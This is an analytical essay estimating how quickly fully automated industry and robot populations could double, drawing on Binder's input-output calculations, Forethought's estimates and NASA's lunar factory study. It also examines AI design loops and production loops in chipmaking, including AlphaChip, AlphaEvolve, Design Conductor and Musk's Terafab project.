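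Later papers on space industry differ on how complete closure has to be. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, considers nearly 100% closure, including the tools that make the parts, the most critical requirement. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that a fully closed factory would need more kinds of manufacturing, which would make it heavier than a factory with 80% closure that imports a fifth of each copy's mass. It favors building up the industry gradually.

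*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models such a gradual approach, in which rockets land a total of as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. People operate the machines remotely at first, and the industry makes more and more of its own parts until it reaches full closure. At the end it has anywhere from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoids. Closure can therefore rise while an industry grows, and early imports don't rule out exponential growth later, though they do mean that people or firms outside the loop determine much of the early pace.

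### What has to be copied

The robots in the NASA design weigh about 21 tonnes in total, including 4 tonnes of mobile robots that assemble and repair things. The solar panels weigh 22 tonnes, and the chemical plant weighs between 15 and 76. If the assembly robots copied only themselves, they would soon run out of parts.

The same is true of humanoids. A set of machines can reproduce if together they can make every machine in the set, so a single Optimus robot doesn't need to contain a mine, a smelter, a chip factory and a power station. Forethought also expects many kinds of machine to replicate together in a network of factories, and thinks that single robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves.

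The world economy already makes all its own machines with the help of its human workers. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that an economy with people in it can replicate too. Musk's robots would have to replace people in the existing economy rather than create a self-reproducing industry from nothing, and closure would rise as they took over more tasks. It is hard to say how much of that economy they would have to copy, because nobody knew in 1980 how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

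A simpler robot would make this easier. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the need for closure favours simple designs and common minerals that can serve several purposes. A humanoid with 50 actuators for each hand and forearm, and a chip that only a few factories can make, is close to the opposite. Some of the robots in a growing industry might therefore be simpler machines that do one job and contain fewer parts, rather than humanoids.

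Robots take longer to reproduce if they must also copy the system that supports them. Suppose a humanoid could do as much work in six months as went into making it, but each additional humanoid also needs mines, factories and power stations that take four times as much work to build. The total is five times the work of making the robot alone, so a humanoid would need two and a half years to do it. If robots start helping as soon as they are finished, their number then doubles every 21 months instead of every four.

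## How quickly could fully automated industry double?

The last example relied on a guess that the mines, factories and power stations behind a humanoid take four times as much work to build as the humanoid itself. Official statistics can replace that guess, because they record how much equipment each industry owns and what it buys from the others. Forethought and the physicist Damon Binder both used such data to estimate how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work, and both got a doubling time of about a year.

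### Two quick estimates

The simpler method compares what machines are worth with what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new machinery a year, it takes a year to produce its own equivalent. Forethought applies this to the whole of US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives 2.1 years. (Forethought's note prints these totals in billions, and a table in its appendix turns the ratio upside down, but two years is the right result.)

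Forethought then shortens this to a year or less. The estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but Forethought expects running factories day and night to more than make up for that. It also thinks AI could manage the same equipment two to four times as productively.

The ratio is an average for existing factories and may not apply to new ones. These factories add value with the help of human workers, and much of what they make is food or medicine, which can't be turned into machinery. A carmaker that doubled its plants would also need more steel and electricity, and the ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that would supply them.

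Forethought's second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and Forethought's ideal robot does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of building the factory, because the owner spreads the building cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots is to double in T years, new factories have to pay for themselves in T years too, which makes each robot's share of the building cost 10/T times as large.

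Forethought doesn't say how large the slice is. If it is 20% of the robot's cost, the doubling time has to satisfy

T = (100,000 / 240,000) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 10/T)

which gives T = 1.1 years. Even if the factory accounted for the entire cost, T would be only 2.0 years. Haste costs money as well, since doubling in five months would mean putting up factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. Forethought thinks both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of two years. It settles on about a year or less, because AI would also replace the human planning and engineering that go into making a robot.

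It puts less weight on this method than on the first. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### Counting what every industry needs

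Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) accounts for the missing mines and power stations by including every industry. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which are official statistics showing how much each industry uses of every industry's product.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines, including the equipment for power stations, and the other makes electricity. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of factories and 20 cents of electricity. Making $1 of electricity a year takes $5 of power stations.

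Suppose the economy makes $5 of machines a year, using $5 of factories and $1 of electricity from $5 of power stations. The new machines add 50% a year to this $10 stock, which doubles in 1.4 years. Counting only the factories would give growth of 100% a year and a doubling time of eight months. If a tenth of the full stock wears out every year, growth falls from 50% to 40%, and doubling takes 1.7 years.

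The full calculation has hundreds of industries but the same structure. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the electricity in the example. Dx replaces equipment that has worn out, and gKx is new equipment. The tables supply A, D and K, and the task is to find the mix of industries x for which g is as high as possible. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing automaton, solved this problem in a paper on economic growth that appeared in English in 1945. The best mix leaves out anything that other industries don't need, such as toys or restaurant meals.

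Each industry in this model needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as in the weakest-link model. A factory short of copper can't switch to aluminium, although a real one often could, so the estimate is conservative in this respect. The calculation also avoids a problem with Forethought's ratio, which rises if manufacturers simply charge more. If the price of machine tools doubles for every buyer, the dollar values of machine-tool output and of the tools each customer needs both double, so g stays the same.

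Binder takes A from the US tables for 2017, which track 402 industries, and uses 398 of them. He uses other official data for how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings. He adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, since private industry couldn't run without them. That raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

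### The result and how it changes

If labour cost nothing and factories kept their current hours, the growth rate g would be 0.61 a year and output would double every 1.1 years. Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology, so machines do every job using 2017 methods. The result is for physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to be very meaningful.

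He then adds the cost of the machines that replace people. A $30,000 humanoid working around the clock does the work of about four people and pays for itself in six weeks. Its AI runs in a data centre, where each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and replaces about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

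The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in years. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Present hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
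| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. Paying for robots and computers makes little difference, because in the fastest-growing economy making robots takes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction and machinery take up 37%, compared with 6% in the United States today. The robot's payback time of six weeks is therefore a very poor guide to how fast robots could multiply.

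Growth would slow, though, if robots and computers cost ten times as much. Binder's earlier figures show the doubling time rising from 0.9 to 1.5 years for factories that run day and night, and from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present hours. Yet in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a later summary for general readers, Binder (2026) writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

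Replacing fossil fuels with solar power would slow growth, and the table's third row includes only part of that effect. If solar panels with four hours of batteries replaced all fossil fuels, doubling would take 1.5 years at projected 2030 costs and 1.9 years at 2023 costs, compared with 0.9 years for the fossil-fuelled economy. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the version of the calculation on the forum LessWrong, objected that four hours of batteries is nowhere near enough for reliable power. Binder agreed, so an all-solar economy would probably grow even more slowly.

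The fourth row covers construction time. Materials that sit in an unfinished factory for L years could have been producing more machines, so each dollar of them counts as e^(gL) dollars, where g is the growth rate. Binder assumes that materials for buildings wait six months on average, which means construction takes about a year, because materials arrive gradually. At a growth rate of 0.59, that makes buildings count for about a third more. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Even an average wait of two years for buildings, with none for equipment, would lengthen the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

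Consumption has the largest effect, but the production data can't determine it. The last row uses an economic formula for how a society might divide output between consumption and growth. Binder's later article instead assumes that people reinvest half of output, which gives a doubling time of 20 months. Either split would be a large change from today, since Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

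Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the doubling times range from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany and average 1.3. He found no reliable data for China, but expects its industry to double somewhat faster because it uses more labour.

### Would new factories be as productive as old ones?

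Binder's capital figures are also averages, based on the depreciated value of equipment. A press that has lost half its value may still stamp as many parts as a new one, but to double its output a firm would have to pay full price for another press. If much of American industry is like this, the figures understate the cost of new capacity and overstate g. New plants may also have to be built on worse sites, further from ports and cheap power.

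The official capital data also cover only about 70 broad industries, not 398, so Binder gives each smaller industry the same amount of capital per dollar of output as the group it belongs to. A chip fab, which has some of the most expensive machinery in the world, gets the average for its group. Binder acknowledges that this could hide a semiconductor bottleneck.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. An economy without human workers would not need staff car parks or comfortable factory temperatures. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that leaving out the capital that exists only to serve workers raises g to 1.15 a year for factories running day and night, before any delays. Doubling then takes about seven months, or 17 months if the economy runs on solar power. It is hard to say which errors are larger, but none looks big enough to lengthen the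 doubling time from a year to a decade.

### What if machines can't do every job?

Everything so far starts from the day when machines can do all the work. Binder thinks that day will follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are just two rigid fingers worked by a cable.

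This is the strongest reply to Brooks's view that humanoids need human-like hands and touch. It isn't conclusive, because most people with a hook have another hand to help, and a remote operator is often much slower than someone doing the work in person. Slow robots would still build other robots, but g would be lower.

Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do a few jobs. If people had to do one task in 20, he says, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings. This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. Former drivers and cashiers could help to load trucks within weeks, but very few of them could repair the machines that print circuits on chips.

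Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right about the growth rates, which assume full automation and would be the same whether the chance of it happening this century were 5% or 95%. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He argues that competition between countries and companies would lead someone to go ahead with it, but regulation or weak demand could still interfere.

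### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy doesn't have the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with $9 of factories and $1 of power stations instead of $5 of each. The power stations supply only 20 cents of electricity a year, enough to make $1 of machines. Most of the factories stand idle until more power stations are built, and the total stock grows by 10% in the first year rather than 50%.

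In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could change what it produces while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size and assumes new capital is productive immediately. At present factory hours, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 1.9 years later. If factories run day and night, the two doublings take 2.4 and 1.4 years. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires.

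If half of output goes to investment and construction delays last half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If only 30% goes to investment and delays last a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. These results assume a planner directs every investment well from the first day, which no real economy would manage. They also assume full automation arrives in an economy like today's, but firms would probably have started building more machinery before then.

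In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of GDP into a separate automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% of GDP, doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because seven doublings multiply the smaller sector by 128.

In Binder's model, if factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, doubling roughly every year. Musk's prediction of a billion robots within a decade would be consistent with this if the decade began when robots could do every job. They could do very few when he made the forecast.

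Forethought expects a large gain from AI that directs human workers, even before robots take over. People could wear phones or other devices with cameras, and the AI would advise each of them in real time, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. It estimates that average workers would become about twice as productive, nearly matching the best, and that average firms would become about three times as productive. Office workers who moved to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

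The factor for firms comes from the productivity gap between average and highly productive firms, which partly reflects better equipment. Forethought allows for this by using a smaller gap than it does for workers. But it multiplies the extra workers by their extra productivity without allowing for the fact that they would have to share the same machines. If output rises with labour to the power 0.6, a common assumption in economics, twice as many workers who are each twice as productive would multiply output by 4^0.6, or 2.3, rather than by 4. Multiplying this by the factor of three for better firms gives a total of about 7.

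A sevenfold or tenfold increase in output would be an enormous change, but it would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. It would give the robots a larger industrial base to start from, but it would not make their number grow exponentially.

### How independent are these estimates?

Forethought and Binder agree partly because they worked from the same idea. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting its first method, and Arnscheidt did much of the early work for Binder's series. Both analyses use capital data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and compare a robot's cost with a worker's wage. The two results are therefore closer to one estimate worked out in two ways than to two separate estimates. The results for other countries are a better check on the American data, though not on the method.

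Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, had earlier argued in interviews that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, a shorter time than Binder's figure. He said even this could be conservative, because some complex organisms reproduce in days. The comparison with organisms doesn't rely on economic statistics, but it depends on how well machines could imitate biology, so it doesn't confirm what factories could do with 2017 methods.

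Binder says his result also agrees with work on full automation by the economists Robin Hanson (2001) and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023). Hanson's agreement is stronger evidence than Forethought's, because his 2001 work can't have used the 2017 tables. The one-year replication time of NASA's lunar factory was an assumption, so it doesn't count as further evidence.

### How fast could it eventually become?

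Learning could considerably shorten a one-year doubling time. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots does, growth would be eight times as fast after 1.8 years. At the slow end of Forethought's range, where the growth rate doubles only once for every five doublings of the number of robots, reaching that speed would take 6.8 years.

Forethought uses animals to estimate the eventual limit on how fast robots could multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions. Fruit flies take a week to grow from egg to adult and can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Bacteria multiply faster still, but Forethought doubts that anything so simple could build complex machines. It concludes that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit.

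Animals don't provide a bound of that kind. A fly that reproduces in a week proves that some things can reproduce in a week, but machines might be faster or might never come close. Flies also have an easier job than a robot industry, which has to start with ore. They eat sugar and protein that plants and yeast have already made, much as von Neumann's automaton picks finished parts from its reservoir. Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on light, air, water and minerals, and Binder notes that the fastest double in a couple of hours. But algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

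Forethought's other approach shows the problem with extending learning curves too far. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids using 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as people have ever built. If learning continued until there were that many, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on optimistic ones. No factory can copy itself in under a second, so at least the steepest of these curves must level off well before that point.

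Heat limits how large the economy can get rather than how fast it can grow. Forethought thinks world energy use could grow between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, or 10 to 13 doublings, before the Earth warmed too much. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth would reach that limit in little more than a decade unless machines used energy more efficiently.

Binder examines how the energy needed to build an energy supply limits the speed of industrial growth. Even with no other constraint, solar panels could not multiply faster than they generate the energy used to make them. Present-day panels take about a year to generate that much, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designs a plastic film that lasts one year, weighs about 100 grams per square metre and unrolls across the ground. Combined with iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the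 film would generate the energy used to make the whole system in 10.4 days.

The factories that make the film take energy to build as well. In an economy growing at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so faster growth leaves less time to recover that energy. The payback time becomes T + gC, where T is 10.4 days and C measures the energy in the factories. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time, the limit is given by

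gT + g²C = 1

Binder estimates C at 154 days squared, which gives growth of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Better chemistry wouldn't shorten this much. Even if every material took only the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the system would still need about three days to generate the energy used to build it, not counting the factories.

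Nobody has built this system. It depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate the smallest plant for each of 36 production steps. Relative to their throughput, most of the plants need up to six times less energy to build than their present-day equivalents, but the trucks need 19 times less.

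Energy is also only one part of an industrial economy. When Binder makes it free in his model of present-day industry, g rises only from 1.15 to 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks robots and silicon chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because their supply chains are longer and they are more complex to make.

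## Can chip production join the loop?

Binder's worry about chips is serious for robots, which depend on chips on board and in data centres. Two feedback loops could increase the supply. In the design loop, AI finds better chip designs or ways to make chips, and the improved chips run more AI. In the production loop, AI and robots build more fabs (chip factories) and more of the machines inside them. The design loop would raise C in Musk's product, while the production loop would remove a limit on N, the number of robots.

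In its 2025 analysis of three types of intelligence explosion, Forethought distinguishes both loops from the one in which AI improves its own software. Better software can run on existing computers almost immediately, but a better chip must first be made in a fab. A much larger supply of chips requires new fabs, so the production loop has the longest delays. Forethought thinks each loop could speed up AI progress even without the others. It estimates that the three together could multiply effective computation by 10^20 to 10^30 before reaching physical limits. That is 66 to 100 doublings, an extrapolation far beyond any existing technology.

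The minimum energy a computation needs limits growth in the chip design loop, while the supply of energy and materials limits the production loop. If world energy use can double 10 to 13 times, as Forethought thinks, the number of chips in use can too, without taking a larger share of the energy. The production loop could therefore run for a long time, but it would start slowly.

### AlphaChip and its critics

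To design a chip, engineers describe what the circuit should do, check the description, and turn it into a layout that shows where every component and wire goes. AlphaChip, which Google introduced in 2020, does part of the layout. It places large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid. By trial and error, it learns to improve the layout's score, which is based on estimated wire length and on how crowded the components and wires are. Its developers claimed in the journal *Nature* in 2021 that it could match or beat human layouts in under six hours.

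Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that train and run its AI. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of AlphaChip's developers, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the layouts improved with each generation. If so, this is a working design loop, though it covers only one step of chip design.

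Researchers outside Google have not been able to confirm the advantage. When a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tested the method in 2023, Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped the pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other circuits. They also said the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen circuits designed for outdated manufacturing processes. Kahng also has a stake in the result, as the senior author of a paper on a rival method.

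Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since rerun their tests to answer these objections. The revised text of their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reports tests with Google's own pre-trained model, newer manufacturing processes and twice the suggested amount of training. On a circuit that Google had published, AlphaChip took 55 hours on eight graphics processors and scored 0.761, where lower is better. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the layout worse, scored 0.750 in 11 hours without any graphics processors.

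AlphaChip did beat annealing on one of the largest circuits, scoring 0.943 to annealing's 0.956 (lower is better). But the human layout of that circuit needed 7% less wire, and Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's score poorly predicts the finished chip's quality.

The outside tests cover only the public version, and Google may have a better one. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial programs in a blind internal study in 2020, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, not counting ties. The software licences forbid Google to publish such comparisons, so nobody else can check them. Goldie and colleagues also argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into chips worth billions of dollars just to defend a research paper. That is a good reason to think the layouts are fit for use, but it doesn't show how much they improved the chips.

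### From one circuit to a whole chip

Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps the changes that score best in automatic tests. One change removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, the main operation in AI. Google checked that the circuit still gave correct results and added it to a forthcoming TPU, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit, possibly the same one, in the next generation of TPUs. Google gives no figure for the improvement to the chip.

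Such gains can be small, as a related software result shows. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to propose code changes, made one routine used in training Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the routine took up about 5% of the training time. AI is improving its own production here, but it would take about 70 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

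In 2026, AI agents began to design whole chips, although simple ones. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent from their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word brief into the complete layout of a processor in 12 hours. They compare its performance to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 they had asked for. Its layout follows an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and no fab manufactures chips to that model.

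Two months later, the same team reported on a new version that used language models released in April and could handle tasks 80 times as large. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent designed a language-model accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units in 80 hours. The agent fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. It also found and corrected an error in how one of its circuits calculated exponentials. The test with a complete language model covered only a very short text, because the team had few servers for simulation.

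By November, *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) had reported an agent that turned a written specification into a layout for a small system built around a processor. The agent needed no human intervention after the start, and the layout passed the physical checks that come before manufacture. All three results come from the agents' developers and concern designs rather than manufactured chips. Still, AI has gone from placing components to producing complete layouts in a few years, so today's design limits may not last long.

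### Does faster design mean better chips?

A leading-edge chip costs more than $400 million to develop and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to Krishna and colleagues. Checking the design is often more than half of the spending, because a software update can't fix a circuit once the fab has made it. A new set of masks, the patterned plates the fab uses to print the circuit, costs more than $30 million for the newest processes.

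In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) warns against reading too much into the speedups that software vendors announce. Synopsys, for example, reports reaching a validated description of a circuit up to 50 times faster, but this is only one part of the work. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another six to manufacture and test. If AI makes the entire design stage ten times faster, the total falls from 30 months to 8.4. Even if design took no time, the total would be six months.

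Design mistakes add to the delay. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. If each of the others needs one more six-month round, the average project takes about five months longer. AI that checks designs more thoroughly could therefore save more time than AI that writes them faster. But the checking has to be independent of the design work because, as Wang points out, an agent can misread a requirement and then write tests based on the same misreading.

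A shorter cycle also doesn't guarantee faster progress, since a company could release chips four times as often with only a quarter as much improvement in each.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The history of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, suggests that improvements do get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

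This counts against the design loop because the steady exponential depended on exponential growth in research effort. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and his co-authors studied, the 18-fold increase in research effort amounted to about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research effort therefore had to double about once for every five doublings of the transistor count. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of the transistor count would take about 15% longer than the one before. If the next doubling took two years, the tenth one after it would take eight.

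AI researchers could change this, because their number depends on chips. If chips become twice as fast, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that chip performance q keeps pace with the transistor count, and that R is the research effort. The historical pattern then gives

growth rate of q = k × R / q^(1/5)

where k is a constant. If AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to q, the growth rate rises with q^(4/5), which is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. Starting from 24 months, the next ones would take about 14, 8, 4.5 and 2.6 months.

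So the same figures that show how expensive Moore's law has become also suggest that the loop could accelerate if research effort grew along with the chips. The weak point is the assumption that AI can supply everything that research spending used to buy, because chip researchers also need test wafers, prototype machines and measurements. If thought can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. A doubling time of 2.6 months is also shorter than it takes to make one advanced chip, and a new design provides no extra computing power until a fab has produced it in quantity.

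Better simulation could replace some of the experiments. Substrate, an American start-up developing a new kind of chip-printing machine, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations several times faster, according to Google DeepMind. With faster simulations, researchers could reject more bad ideas before testing the best ones in a fab, but they would still need real wafers to find what the simulations had left out.

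### From an empty site to a working chip

The production loop starts with construction. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took about 680 days on average, and about 740 in the United States. Recent ones can take longer. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Robots could work through the night and make up for a shortage of pipefitters and electricians. But they would need more than general construction skills, because a fab requires extremely clean air, very stable floors and long runs of piping for gases and chemicals.

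Chip factories also need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines at commercial scale. Inside each one, a laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets a second to produce the light, and exceptionally smooth mirrors direct it onto the wafer. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. If chipmakers wanted ten times as many factories, ASML and its suppliers would have to expand roughly tenfold, unless each machine could print more wafers or another company developed an alternative.

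Humanoids might one day help assemble lithography machines. But the work depends on specialised suppliers and skilled technicians, and more hands would not much speed up polishing and measuring a mirror. If nothing could replace this outside input, it would stop exponential growth, because a new fab can't use an incomplete lithography machine.

Once the fab is running, a wafer for an advanced chip takes about three months to go through more than a thousand steps, including depositing, printing and etching layer after layer. More machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through its steps in order.

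A new fab also produces many faulty chips at first. Its yield is the share of chips that work. If defects land on the wafer at random, the yield is approximately

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With D = 0.5, a small chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61%, but a large data-centre chip of 8 has a yield of only 2%. If engineers reduce D to 0.1, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. The fab then turns out about 25 times as many working large chips with the same machines. AI that traces the causes of defects could be very valuable here. When engineers change an early step, though, they may have to wait months to see the finished chip, although measurements along the way give them some earlier clues.

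Processors also need memory, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the world's supply of the main type. Krishna and colleagues described memory as in short supply in May 2026. Their agent's accelerator uses a Google method that shrinks part of a language model's working memory by a factor of 4.3, so better algorithms can offset some of the shortage. For that one use, the saving is equivalent to about two doublings of the memory supply, after which further growth would again depend on how many memory chips the fabs can make.

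These delays slow the production loop even when fabs are very profitable. Suppose a fab earns enough in a year to pay for another one, so g = 1 in the earlier formula r = g × e^(−rL). If it takes three years from paying for a fab to getting good chips, chip production doubles every two years. If robots and AI cut the delay to one year, as in the earlier example, the doubling time is still 15 months.

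### How much would robots save?

Fabs employ few people for such expensive factories. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights put labour at less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer, and equipment at well over two-thirds. Overhead vehicles already carry the wafers from machine to machine. If humanoids did all the remaining work for free, a fab could make about 2% more chips on the same budget.

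A rough calculation for one planned fab gives a higher labour share but supports the same conclusion. SpaceX and Tesla will initially spend $16.8 billion on a Texas plant that will employ at least 3,000 people, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). That is $5.6 million per job. At $150,000 each, 3,000 employees would cost $450 million a year, while writing off the plant over five years would cost $3.4 billion a year. Labour would then be 12% of the total, and less once chemicals, gases and electricity are included.

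Robots could save much more by building and equipping a fab than by running it. Suppose that equipment and buildings account for 75% of the cost of a wafer, and that 40% of their price ultimately pays for labour at toolmakers, builders and their suppliers. If robots did all that work for free, a wafer would cost 30% less, or 32% less if they also replaced the fab's own staff. The same money would then buy about 47% more chips. The 40% is a guess, and the saving would arrive slowly because today's fabs have already paid for their machines.

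Even this would be a one-time gain of little more than half a doubling. But the cost of the machines may matter less than a shortage of people who can build and install them. If so, robots with those skills could let ASML and its suppliers expand faster, which would do more for the loop than making each machine cheaper.

### Terafab

In March 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips on an enormous scale, because he doesn't expect existing suppliers to expand fast enough. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* quotes him as saying, "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips." One type of chip would go into Optimus robots and Tesla's cars, and another into data centres in space.

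Musk measures the goal by the electricity the chips would use. He estimates that the world makes about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year and that his companies will eventually need around a terawatt, or 50 times as much. That increase requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 11 years if output doubled every two years, or seven if it doubled every 15 months. He gave no date for reaching the goal or making the first chip.

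His plan is to put processor and memory production, packaging, testing and mask-making in one building, so that engineers can make a chip, test it, change the mask and try again without sending anything elsewhere. This would help with yield as well as design. But if transport between sites takes two weeks of a 14-week cycle, removing it allows only 17% more attempts a year. The other 12 weeks are mostly processing.

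The project now has two sites. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that work on a research fab at Tesla's Austin factory began in April, and that the main plant is planned for Grimes County, north-west of Houston. Tesla's October 2026 update said construction in Austin was continuing and the company planned to commission equipment in 2027. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that the $16.8 billion first phase in Grimes County was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October.

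SpaceX has told the county that it will invest $55 billion in the first phase and perhaps as much as $119 billion in total. The plant is supposed to have 100 million square feet, so the first phase comes to $550 per square foot. That might pay for an ordinary industrial building, but a fully equipped fab costs far more, so most of the space will presumably remain empty or unbuilt for some time. TSMC alone invested about $41 billion in 2025, and at that rate it would spend $119 billion in about three years. It's hard to see how that sum could pay for 50 times the world's present output of AI chips.

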